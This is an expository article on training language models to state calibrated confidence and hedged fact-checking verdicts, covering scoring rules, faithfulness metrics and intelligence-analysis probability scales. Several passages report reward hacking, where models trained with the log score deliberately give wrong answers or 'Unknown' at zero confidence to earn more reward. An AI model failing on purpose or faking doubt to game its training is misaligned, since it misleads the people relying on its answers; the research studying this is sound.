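Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers usually train them with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. In July 2025, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed an alternative, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model writes four labelled parts: its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what could be wrong with that answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1. With $z$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ now standing for confidence in the answer, the reward is

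$$R = z-(q-z)^2$$

A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99 points. A wrong answer loses 0.81 points at 90% confidence but only 0.01 at 10%.

Damani and colleagues prove that a model can't increase its expected reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence, even though this would be perfectly calibrated. Whatever the answer, the best confidence to state is its true chance of being right. Among answers with honest confidence, the one most likely to be right gets the highest expected reward. An answer with honest confidence and chance $p$ of being right gets $p-p(1-p)=p^2$ on average, which rises with $p$, while the deliberate error gets 0.

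They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a test whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked facts it needed. For each question the model wrote 32 responses, and training made the ones with higher rewards more likely. The table compares RLCR with ordinary training for correctness, on HotpotQA and on six tests not used in this training, which cover trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

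| | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Unfamiliar tests: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The middle row matches what a model would score by claiming to be 100% sure every time. The model in that row was wrong on 37% of the HotpotQA questions and 46% of the others, and its calibration errors were the same two figures. Its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance. Training for correctness lowered the calibration error on HotpotQA only because more of the answers were right. The error rose on the unfamiliar tests, where accuracy barely changed.

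This comparison is a little unfair to the ordinary model, which had never been trained to state a confidence and was asked for one only in a line at the end. But when Damani and colleagues gave it the same instructions to analyse its uncertainty, its error on HotpotQA fell only to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

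Other experiments find that correctness-only training damages calibration, though by very different amounts. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) reports that calibration error on unfamiliar tests rose from 0.34 to 0.48 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.44 to 0.53 for a version of Llama, but only from 0.49 to 0.50 for Qwen2.5-7B. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared a range of rewards on small models and found that correctness-only training tended to produce the most overconfidence. This training gives the same reward whatever confidence the model states, so it gives the model no incentive to state its confidence accurately.

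In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) got a similar improvement with a reward of $2q-q^2$ for a right answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one, which is the RLCR reward multiplied out. Calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and the share of errors they class as strongly overconfident fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. Accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. They think the training sharpened a signal the model already had, because its internal states changed mainly in how they led to the stated number.

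After RLCR training, a model's confidence is still off by an average of 21 percentage points on unfamiliar tests. That error is too large to justify rating a claim as at most 1% likely to be true.

### Training the number itself

ConfTuner gets by without reinforcement learning. After the model has answered, the software reads the probability it gives to writing each number from 0 to 100 as its confidence. If $\pi_i$ is the probability of writing the number $i$, the loss is

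$$\ell=\sum_{i=0}^{100}\pi_i\left(z-\frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

Li and colleagues call this the tokenized Brier score (a token is a word or piece of a word, here a number). Suppose the answer is wrong and the model is equally likely to write "90" or "20". The loss is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.425, and the model can lower it by moving probability from "90" to "20". Li and colleagues prove that the expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number nearest to its real chance of being right, which is 67 if that chance is two in three.

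Training on HotpotQA cut the average calibration error across five tests from 0.28 to 0.11 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.44 to 0.19 for Ministral-8B. Qwen2.5-7B improved less, from 0.38 to 0.29. A model trained on percentages also separated right from wrong answers better than the alternatives when it had to express its confidence as "high", "medium" or "low", though slightly worse than it did with numbers.

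### Later work on the training

A reward for good numbers helps only if the model tries different numbers. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled answers from three open models before any such training and found fewer than 5% with a confidence below 50%. Most of the rest clustered on a few high values, including for wrong answers. Reinforcement learning adjusts each number in proportion to how often the model already states it, so a number the model hardly ever states hardly changes. (The gradient of ConfTuner's loss has the same form, so it should suffer from this too.)

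Training Qwen3-8B with RLCR reduced calibration error but didn't improve AUROC. The model shifted among the few confidence values it usually gave until its average confidence matched its overall accuracy. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their remedy is a round of supervised training before RLCR. The model answers each question 50 times, and each answer's target is halfway between the model's success rate on that question and 1 if the answer is right, or 0 if it is wrong. If the model gets a question right 20% of the time, its right answers get a target of 60% and its wrong ones 10%, which average to 20%. The researchers then pick training examples so that every target appears equally often. This extra training reduced RLCR's calibration error from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to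 0.182 on unfamiliar tests.

They also compared ways of expressing confidence. With the supervised stage included, AUROC on mathematics was 0.80 when the model used "low", "medium" and "high", 0.84 when it used a digit from 0 to 9, and 0.86 when it used percentages. On unfamiliar tests the order was the same, but scores ranged only from 0.68 to 0.71. So finer scales carry more information, but going from ten levels to a hundred adds very little.

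Lee and Lee dispute that RLCR leaves accuracy intact. In their mathematics tests, it scored 54.8% against 56.9% for correctness-only training with Qwen2.5-7B, and 52.1% against 59.5% with Llama. There is no contradiction with the theorem, which describes the best possible behaviour under the reward and doesn't guarantee that training reaches it. Their own method, RL-ARC, has the model state a second confidence, $r$, in its reasoning. A right answer then loses points for any gap between the two confidences, and a wrong answer loses points for a high $r$:

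$$R_{\text{ARC}}=\begin{cases}1-(1-q)^2-\lambda_1(q-r)^2 & \text{if right}\\ -q^2-\lambda_2r^2 & \text{if wrong}\end{cases}$$

With Llama this recovered more than half of the lost accuracy. On unfamiliar tests it reduced Qwen2.5-7B's calibration error from RLCR's 0.20 to 0.16.

However, with the extra terms, a model no longer scores best by stating its true chance of being right. If both weights $\lambda$ are 1, the best pair of numbers has $q=p/(1+p(1-p))$. A model with a 50% chance of being right should then say 40%, and one with a 99% chance should say 98%. I suspect RL-ARC is better calibrated on unfamiliar tests partly because lowering the stated probability offsets the usual overconfidence.

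*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended RLCR to questions with several plausible answers. The model gives three answers with a confidence for each, such as tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%. Compared with single-answer RLCR, the calibration error of the first answer fell from 0.53 to 0.37 on coding problems and stayed very low on medical diagnosis. On HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, the error rose from 0.13 to 0.31. The model tended to make its three confidences add up to 100%, although the right answer was among the three less than 30% of the time. A verdict on a single claim avoids this problem because "true" and "false" cover every possibility, so their probabilities should add up to 100%.

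### What the scores pay at the far end of the scale

A claim with a 10% chance of being true is probably false, and one with a 1% chance is definitely false. To calculate how much a model loses by confusing the two, we subtract the expected score for the honest number from the expected score for the number it states.

| Real chance | Stated chance | Brier cost | Log cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.0081 | 0.071 |
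| 45% | 54% | 0.0081 | 0.016 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.0081 | 0.144 |

The two scores use different units, so their penalties are comparable only within a column. The Brier penalty is the square of the gap, which is nine points in every row. Saying 54% instead of 45% makes little practical difference, but it gets the same Brier penalty as blurring "definitely" into "probably". The log score penalizes blurring "definitely" into "probably" more than four times as heavily as saying 54% instead of 45%, and it penalizes turning "probably false" into "definitely false" nine times as heavily.

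Suppose half the claims a model sees have a 1% chance of being true and half have a 10% chance, and it gives 5.5% for all of them. Its average Brier score is only 0.002 worse than if it gave the correct probabilities, so training does little to teach it to tell the two kinds of claim apart. The usual calibration error wouldn't reveal the problem. Damani and colleagues sort answers by stated confidence into ten groups, each ten percentage points wide. All of this model's answers would fall in the lowest group, where 5.5% matches the share of claims that are true.

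Damani and colleagues reject the log score, though it looks like the better choice, because it has no upper limit. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer (0 for a wrong one) minus the log score. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right then earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The model can earn more, 0, by deliberately giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

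They tested this on a toy task in which the model saw up to five random draws and had to predict the next one. When trained with the log score, the model almost always gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence, and its accuracy was zero. With the Brier score, it was right 34% of the time. They did not see this behavior on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5% with the log score and 62.1% with the Brier score.

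Tan and colleagues did see deliberate failure on real questions. They calculate that a model gets more reward by failing on purpose whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%. They trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, on HotpotQA with paragraphs missing. Its accuracy on questions of medium difficulty was 43% with correctness-only training and 6% with the log reward, and it sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. With all the paragraphs included, the log reward lowered accuracy by only about one point. Accuracy returned to normal when they shrank the log term to about a fifth of its size, so that deliberate failure increases the reward only when the chance of being right is below 1 in 203.

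### The loophole closes when the claim is fixed

All of this depends on the model being free to choose an answer that is sure to be wrong. In fact-checking, the model is given a claim and chooses only the probability that it is true. The log score then needs no separate reward for correctness, because the model gets its best expected score by reporting its actual estimate.

The loophole also closes if the model must answer "true" or "false" and add its confidence. Take a claim with a 20% chance of being true. Honest confidence is 80% for "false" and 20% for "true", and the log penalty averages 0.50 either way. "False" therefore scores 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 points on average, and "true" scores 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. Because the log penalty is always the same for both answers, the likelier answer always scores higher.

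The loophole reopens if the model may reply "unknown" and the grader marks that as wrong, because "unknown" at 0% confidence scores 0, while an honest verdict on an evenly balanced claim scores −0.19. Deducting more than 0.19 points for any reply other than the two verdicts closes it again. But this would also rule out "not enough information" as a verdict, even when it is the most useful reply. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model in that position should state "not enough information" with full confidence or guess with a confidence near zero.

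### A graded verdict as a ladder of thresholds

Four cut-points turn a probability into one of five verdicts. For example, we could call a claim definitely false below a 1% chance of being true, probably false from 1% to 40%, unresolved from 40% to 60%, probably true from 60% to 99%, and definitely true above that. We choose a verdict by applying the threshold rule at each cut-point, so the second view contains the first.

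The scores are related in the same way. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first tried putting a random threshold in each training prompt, but the model's abstentions hardly responded to it. They then had the model state a confidence $q$, let software abstain whenever $q$ fell below the threshold, and averaged the score over all thresholds. On the *Nature* scale, where a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention $t$, the average is

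$$\int_0^q z\,dt+\int_q^1 t\,dt=qz+\frac{1-q^2}{2}=\frac12+\frac12\left[z-(q-z)^2\right]$$

The part in square brackets is the RLCR reward. Training with RLCR therefore amounts to training on every threshold at once, with equal weight on each. Weights proportional to $1/(t(1-t))$ give the log score instead. A threshold of 0.99 then counts about 25 times as much as one of 0.5, which is why the log score penalizes mistakes at the ends of the scale so much more heavily. Tan and colleagues prove more generally that a model never gains by failing on purpose exactly when its reward is a weighted mixture of threshold scores, with or without a fixed bonus for being right.

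Wu and colleagues compared the two weightings on Qwen3-4B, using competition mathematics. Equal weights gave better calibration on the 2024 problems, with a calibration error of 0.032 against 0.075. The weights that favour the extremes did more to raise the ratio of right to wrong answers across thresholds. Each weighting was trained with a different algorithm, so the weights may not explain the whole difference. The equal-weights model's calibration also partly transferred to obscure factual questions, where its error fell from 0.82 to 0.46. That matched Gemini 2.5 Pro but was far behind GPT-5's 0.10, and both are now old models.

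Nothing forces a designer to choose between these two weightings. For a five-level verdict, all the weight can go on the four cut-points. At the 1% cut-point, let a verdict of "definitely false" cost 99 points if the claim is true, and any higher verdict cost 1 point if it is false. Setting the other three in the same way and adding them up gives these penalties:

| Verdict | Penalty if the claim is true | Penalty if it is false |
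|---|---|---|
| Definitely false | 102.5 | 0 |
| Probably false | 3.5 | 1 |
| Unresolved | 2 | 2 |
| Probably true | 1 | 3.5 |
| Definitely true | 0 | 102.5 |

For a claim with a 10% chance of being true, the average penalty is 10.25 points for "definitely false", 2 for "unresolved" and 1.25 for "probably false". "Definitely false" has the lowest average penalty only when the chance drops below 1%. A model could be trained on this table without stating a number, but a number would let readers choose their own cutoffs.

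*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trains models to follow a confidence threshold given in the prompt, on the grounds that stated confidence usually needs an outside rule to turn it into a decision. Needing such a rule matters for a model acting on its own, but it is less of a problem for a published verdict, where the rule consists of four comparisons that anyone can inspect.

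Errors in the training labels are a more serious obstacle. Tan and colleagues warn that grading mistakes can affect a model's confidence. Even a few mistakes matter for probabilities near 0% or 100%. If graders mislabel 2% of claims at random, a claim that is certainly false will be labeled "true" 2% of the time. Under any proper scoring rule, the model's best answer for that claim is then 2%, so a model trained perfectly on those labels would never call anything definitely false.

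## Third view: match the words to the model's own confidence

Scoring rules require training claims labeled true or false. The third view doesn't, because it compares a model's words only with the model's own confidence. Yona and colleagues argue for this view by redefining hallucination as a confident error, meaning wrong information without a suitable qualification. A wrong answer with a suitable hedge then counts as a hypothesis, which the reader can check or ignore. Similarly, people trust a good doctor who doesn't know everything because she separates a firm diagnosis from a guess.

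Yona and colleagues mainly argue that this goal is achievable. Telling truth from error takes information about the world that a model may lack, but anyone who can run a model can measure its confidence and compare that with what the model says. The standard also gives hedges a definite meaning. "I am confident" means that the model would probably give the same answer again, and "I am uncertain" means that it might well give a conflicting one. A model that hedged every answer equally would fail this standard even if its hedges matched its average error rate. They limit the argument to factual questions with a clear answer and exclude contested claims, so it covers only part of fact-checking.

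### The gap between confidence and wording

The measure comes from an earlier paper by Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* They put the same question to the model 20 more times. Their confidence score for a statement is the share of those answers that do not contradict it. A second model scores decisiveness, which is the probability a reader would give the statement from its wording alone. For a response with $n$ statements, confidence $c_i$ and decisiveness $d_i$, faithfulness is

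$$F = 1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|d_i-c_i\right|$$

Suppose a model calls a rumour false, and in ten more attempts it answers "false" six times and "true" four times. Its confidence in "false" is 0.6. The table shows how well different wordings match that confidence. A flat statement counts as fully decisive, and the other decisiveness figures are average ratings from a survey of how people read such phrases.

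| Wording | Decisiveness | Gap | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rumour is false | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| It is almost certain that the rumour is false | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| The rumour is probably false | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| The odds that it is false are better than even | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| The odds that it is false are about even | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| It is unlikely that the rumour is false | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.61 |

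"Better than even" fits best, with "probably false" and "about even" tied behind it, so the measure doesn't show whether this rumour is probably false or unresolved. Ten answers are also too few to tell, because with six "false" answers out of ten, the model's long-run rate of answering "false" could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 83%.

"Definitely false" needs far more samples. Even if all 20 repeated answers agree, the model could still give a different answer up to 14% of the time. Showing that this rate is at most 1% would take about 300 identical answers, and even those would show only that the answer is stable.

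The 2024 method also does not count a refusal as a contradiction. If a model calls the rumour false once and then replies "I don't know" 20 times, the method measures its confidence in "false" as 100%.

To compare models, Yona, Aharoni and Geva sort responses into ten bands of confidence and average the faithfulness scores, giving each band equal weight. The result is called cMFG (conditional mean faithful generation). A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three Gemini models scored 0.52 to 0.57, and none of them hedged. Asking for hedging in the prompt raised the best scores to 0.63 for GPT-4 and 0.70 for Gemini Ultra. Those models are now outdated, but in their 2026 paper Yona and colleagues still put leading models at 0.5 to 0.7.

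They also describe 0.5 as the score of any model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence, which is wrong for a model that words every answer as an even chance. Such a model's average gap across the ten bands is 0.25, so it scores 0.75 even though its wording doesn't show the reader which answers it is more confident in. Several of the improved scores below are close to 0.75.

### Asking for faithful hedges

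*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on ten sets of questions. With no instructions about uncertainty, average cMFG ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. With the best simple prompt chosen for each model and question set, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.62.

Their own method uses a language model to write standing instructions for the model under test. The instructions describe the tested model as highly sensitive to its own uncertainty and list hedges with probabilities from the survey, such as 0.69 for "probably". On PopQA, the set of often obscure facts, the instructions raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 0.57 to 0.75 and Llama-3.1-70B's from 0.53 to about 0.73. Both models still scored about 0.69 without the description of their sensitivity, so most of the gain came from the list of hedges.

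Three graduate students judged how helpfully and reliably the new responses conveyed confidence, compared with responses from a simple hedging prompt. Across 120 cases (40 questions, each put to three models), the new method won 83% of the time. This is some evidence of better hedging. A score of 0.75 alone would not be, because using the same hedge every time would get the same score.

Liu and colleagues also report that two methods for matching confidence to accuracy made the wording much less faithful, with some scores as low as 0.10. If all ten bands contain answers, even the worst possible wording scores 0.2, so something besides the hedging must have affected these results.

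### Training on the model's own answers

In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on its own answers with hedges added. They drew ten answers to each of 5,654 PopQA questions and measured how often the other answers contradicted each one, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers. They then looked up a hedge for that level of agreement and had another model rewrite the answer to include it. Agreement between 0.55 and 0.70 gives "likely", so the six-in-ten verdict above would become "It is likely that the rumour is false".

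The training raised cMFG for OLMo2 13B, a small open model, from 0.52 to 0.78 on PopQA. The model scored 0.76 and 0.77 on two question sets it had not been trained on. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points.

The ends of their scale are poorly suited to fact-checking. Agreement above 0.90 gives "certain", a much lower bar than 99 in 100. Agreement of 0.1 or less gives "impossible", and anything from there to 0.2 gives "almost impossible". The trained model used one of these two phrases in 54% of its PopQA answers. Asked who directed the film *Two of Us*, it sometimes replied that it was "almost impossible" that Roger Michell did. A reader would take that as a denial. But low agreement on an open question may only mean that the model guessed many different names, not that it had any evidence against Michell. The training therefore teaches the model to say a claim is false when it merely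 doesn't know, which was ChatGPT's mistake about Maduro. A true-or-false verdict mostly avoids the problem, because low agreement with "true" usually means high agreement with "false".

### Steering the wording from inside

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, changed how much a model hedges without retraining it. They collected the questions that the model answered with the most and the least hedging, averaged its activations for each group, and subtracted the low-hedging average from the high-hedging one. Adding the resulting direction to the model's activations makes it hedge more, and subtracting it makes its answers blunter.

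The strength of the push depends on semantic entropy, which measures how widely the repeated answers vary in meaning. When a detector flags a likely hallucination and the entropy is higher than the uncertainty expressed in the answer's wording, the software adds more of the hedging direction. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over three sets of trivia questions.

| Response | Before | After |
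|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 48.5% | 46.4% |
| Confident error | 32.4% | 22.3% |
| Hedged error | Almost none | 3.4% |
| Refusal | 19.1% | 27.9% |

After steering, the wording tracked the model's uncertainty better, with the correlation rising from 0.34 to 0.55. Under the third view, hedged answers should replace confident errors, but steering mostly added refusals, which in practice moved the model towards the first view.

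Ji and colleagues also tried pushing in a random direction. On TriviaQA, this cut confident errors from 23.3% to 20.1%, almost as far as the 19.0% they got with the hedging direction. The gap was larger on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, where confident errors fell from 40.2% to 35.2% with a random push and to 26.2% with the hedging direction. So the direction matters, but some of the benefit comes from disturbing the model in any direction.

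### Rewarding the match

Any training of this kind needs a target for how uncertain the model should sound. General measures of similarity between sentences can give a poor one, because "the answer is 52" looks almost the same as "the answer is 53". Shi, Zhang and Ye (2026), in *SAGE*, therefore combine similarity of wording with a check on whether the final answers match. They put the similarities between all pairs of responses into a matrix and scale it so that its diagonal adds up to 1. With $m$ responses and eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, the target uncertainty is

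$$H=-\frac{1}{\log m}\sum_i\lambda_i\log\lambda_i$$

$H$ is 0 if all the responses match and 1 if they have nothing in common. The training method, GUPO, makes the model more likely to state an uncertainty close to $H$. It applies only to the statement of uncertainty, not to the answer.

Shi and colleagues judge the results by correctness. On TriviaQA, the calibration error was 0.031, against 0.118 for the best competing method, and the rank correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.62, against 0.52. On a set of mathematics problems, the correlation was slightly lower than a competing method's, at 0.46 against 0.50.

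The formula needs changing before anyone uses it for true-or-false verdicts. If ten responses give the same reasoning but split six to four on the verdict, the eigenvalues are 0.6 and 0.4, and $H$ is 0.29. An even split gives only 0.30, so the model would learn to state 30% uncertainty about a claim when its responses are split five to five.

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, have the model write a confidence figure for every sentence. The reward is higher when the figures are close to the agreement among sampled responses, and it also counts correctness and ordinary calibration. The new part, RLMF, asks the model to predict what share of its figures are close enough. If it predicts $P$ and the real share is $G$, training multiplies the faithfulness signal from better-than-average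 responses by

$$1+\left[1-(P-G)^2\right]$$

A perfect prediction doubles the signal. A prediction that is off by 0.3 still multiplies it by 1.91, so errors in self-judgement have little effect on the signal unless they are large. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues report improvements of up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning. Part of that improvement could come simply from giving faithful responses more weight.

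In a second stage, another model turns the numbers into hedges that suit the topic and audience. A company could therefore change the wording without repeating the expensive training, and it would still have the numbers. Human judges preferred these hedges to the strongest alternative 96% of the time on average, for qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness.

### When the model is sure and wrong

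A model with training data up to September 2024 might answer "no" every time someone asks whether US forces captured Maduro. "Definitely false" would then be a faithful verdict, though wrong. Yona and colleagues call such errors honest mistakes and say that only better knowledge can remove them. In their 2024 paper, they defend the principle with a thought experiment about a model that has absorbed falsehoods from conspiracy forums. They argue that if the model hedged a claim it was sure of, its words would misrepresent its confidence.

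That is a reasonable account of honesty, but it isn't enough for someone who relies on the verdict. Sun and colleagues found that honest mistakes were common when they asked models for the same verdicts repeatedly. More training can't teach a model about events that happen afterward. A search could, and Yona and colleagues want models to use their own uncertainty to decide when to search. But a model that denies the raid every time looks certain, so by that rule it would skip the search that could correct it.

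The second view has an advantage here. A model can often recognise that a claim concerns events after its knowledge cutoff. If its verdicts on such claims are often wrong, a scoring rule rewards it for lowering its confidence in them. A reward for faithfulness alone would penalise the same caution whenever the model's repeated answers agree. The 2024 paper argues that models can't tell their right answers from their wrong ones well enough, so hedging by correctness would put the same hedge on every answer. That may be true for obscure facts, but for recent events the model can use the date to judge when to be careful. The reward that Liu, Caciularu and colleagues use can allow for this caution, since it counts correctness and calibration as well as faithfulness.

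Some honest mistakes may also be detectable from a model's activations. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives one example, from a model with half a billion parameters. The model's sampled answers to a mathematics question agree on a wrong result, while its activations lie near a direction associated with uncertainty. A model's confidence can therefore be high when measured by agreement among its answers but low when measured from its activations. In such a case, matching the words to agreement would hide the uncertainty.

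The scores depend a good deal on the measure of confidence. With a simple hedging prompt, GPT-4o-mini's cMFG on PopQA was 0.57 when Liu and colleagues measured confidence by agreement, 0.44 when they used the probability of the answer's text, and 0.41 when they used the probability the model gave to its answer being true. They chose agreement for their main experiments because the other measures matched the wording poorly. That choice makes models look more faithful than another measure would.

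### Stale labels and imitated doubt

Yona and colleagues list several obstacles, including that fine-tuning uses fixed examples, while the right hedge depends on what the model knows at the moment. Training a model to answer "I don't know" when it does know the fact teaches it to express doubt it doesn't have. Eikema and colleagues start with accurate labels because they take them from the model's own answers, but they would have to sample again after any substantial update. RLMF measures agreement throughout training, so its targets change with the model until training ends.

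A model could also learn the style of hedging without using any information about its own state. For example, it might hedge whenever a question mentions someone obscure. This would work well on PopQA but fail on an obscure person the model knows well, or on a little-known detail about a celebrity. The model that Eikema and colleagues trained did nearly as well on two other question sets, which is evidence against a very narrow rule, though both sets are also trivia.

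Yona and colleagues point to more direct tests. Researchers can plant a concept in a model's activations and see whether the model reports it, or check whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model does. If the other model predicts the first model's confidence equally well, the first model's hedges may not depend on any information that only it has. Steering avoids much of this problem, because software measures the uncertainty and adjusts the wording.

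Post-training also tends to make assistants more overconfident than the text predictors they came from, so an assistant may keep giving the same answer where the text predictor would have given different ones. The assistant's words could then match its own confidence perfectly and still be less informative than hedges based on the text predictor's confidence.

Finally, a single level of confidence doesn't show why the model is unsure. Yona and colleagues want hedges that separate an ambiguous question ("It depends on what you meant") from missing knowledge ("I do not recall"). None of the training targets above makes that distinction. A model with no evidence about a rumour and a model with balanced evidence could both learn to say the odds are about even.

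## Fourth view: choose the words by what the reader will conclude

A model can describe its confidence accurately and still mislead people who take its words to mean something else. On the fourth view, a graded verdict succeeds when the reader ends up with the right degree of belief, whatever the model's internal state. Sherman Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) describes how US intelligence analysts ran into this problem in 1951.

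Kent sat on the board that wrote forecasts for American policymakers. In March 1951 the board called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". A few days later, a senior State Department official asked Kent what odds the board had in mind. Kent's answer of about 65% startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues, and their figures ranged from 20% to 80%, although they had all agreed to the same sentence.

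Kent's solution was a chart that tied five phrases to odds. He had started with eleven, but the evidence didn't justify such fine distinctions and readers would have missed them. He reserved "possible", with no adjective, for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, to distinguish "we can't tell" from "the chances are about even". Some colleagues, whom he called "poets", argued that many readers wouldn't notice precise wording. Kent deplored this but conceded it was true, and he gave up trying to get an agreed vocabulary.

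### What "unlikely" means on three scales

Two official bodies have since adopted scales of this kind. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets the terms for all US intelligence agencies in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive usually called ICD 203. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) does the same for the IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science. The table gives the narrowest standard term on each scale for the same chance.

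| Chance that the claim is true | Chart of 1964 | US intelligence | Climate panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | No term | No term | Exceptionally unlikely |
| 3% | Almost certainly not | Almost no chance | Very unlikely |
| 15% | No term | Very unlikely | Unlikely |
| 30% | Probably not | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| 42% | Chances about even | Unlikely | About as likely as not |

In ICD 203, "almost no chance" covers 1–5%, "very unlikely" 5–20% and "unlikely" 20–45%. The IPCC's terms overlap, with "exceptionally unlikely" covering 0–1%, "very unlikely" 0–10% and "unlikely" 0–33%. The IPCC's rules would therefore allow an author to call a 0.5% chance "unlikely", but most readers would infer far too high a probability. If "definitely false" means a chance of at most 1 in 100, only the IPCC has a term for it. The IPCC also lets authors state a finding as fact, with no qualifier, when the evidence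 is overwhelming.

Kent noticed that his own chart could mislead readers even when the writer followed it correctly. If something important has a 30% chance of being true, the chart's word for it is "unlikely", but he warned that this would probably sound much more negative than the writer intended. ICD 203's definition of accuracy requires that the message a customer receives is the one the analyst meant to send.

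A scale also does nothing if writers ignore it. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst who wrote and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage of them used the ICD 203 framework. Analysts often just wrote "likely" or "unlikely". This is one person's recollection. The author proposes four bands instead of seven. Software could at least make a chatbot use a scale every time.

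### Why likelihood and confidence go in separate sentences

A likelihood doesn't show how good the evidence behind it is. Under ICD 203, analysts should therefore explain both how likely an event is and how confident they are in the basis for that judgement. They must not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. A hurried reader of "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" might remember only the word "high".

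The rule grew out of senior officials' frustration with assessments that mixed the two ideas, according to a 2019 research note from the National Intelligence University. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, told analysts to separate them. He defined probability as the likelihood of the event, and confidence as the analyst's degree of conviction, which depends mainly on trust in the sources. ICD 203 adopted the rule in 2015, but agencies were issuing new guidance in December 2018 because analysts still disagreed about what the confidence levels meant.

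Part of the trouble is that the two measures aren't independent. In the note's example, it makes sense to forecast with moderate confidence that Sylvania will "probably" invade Freedonia. It wouldn't make sense to say "almost certainly" with low confidence, because poor sources can't make anything almost certain. Likewise, a claim can be probably false on strong or weak evidence, but only strong evidence can make it definitely false. Readers therefore need the statement about evidence most when the verdict is "probably".

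The IPCC has a separate scale for confidence, with five levels from "very low" to "very high". Authors choose a level by judging the evidence and how well it agrees, and Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against reading the levels as probabilities. They expect authors to give a likelihood for an event only when confidence is high or very high. They also forbid using "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. A chatbot that followed this rule would have to tell the user when it had found nothing.

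### Rewarding the reader's forecast

Kent could ask his readers what they had understood, but asking people after every training example would be far too slow. Band, Li and colleagues (2024) therefore used a simulated reader in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*. They call a model linguistically calibrated if its text lets a reader make calibrated forecasts. In their example, a doctor reads a model's note about a patient and estimates the chance of each possible diagnosis.

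The researchers trained Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, in two stages. First, the model wrote many paragraphs on the same topic, and a stronger model merged them into one. If 90% of the original paragraphs named one band and 5% named another, the merged paragraph would express high confidence in the first and mention the second as a possibility. Training on these merged paragraphs taught the model to state its confidence.

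The second stage used reinforcement learning. The model wrote a paragraph, and the simulated reader then answered a related trivia question from it. One small model listed the answers that the paragraph suggested, and another gave each a probability. The main part of the reward was the log score,

$$R=\ln f_y$$

where $f_y$ is the probability that the reader gives to the correct answer $y$. Suppose a rumour has a 20% chance of being true. Text that leaves the reader believing exactly that earns −0.50 on average, text that leaves the reader at 50% earns −0.69, and text that leaves the reader at 1% earns −0.93. A reader who learns nothing is better off than one who hears "definitely false" when the evidence supports only "probably".

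Using the log score this way also closes the loophole in the second view. A model that deliberately gave a wrong answer would leave the reader with no belief in the correct one, so it would get the worst possible reward.

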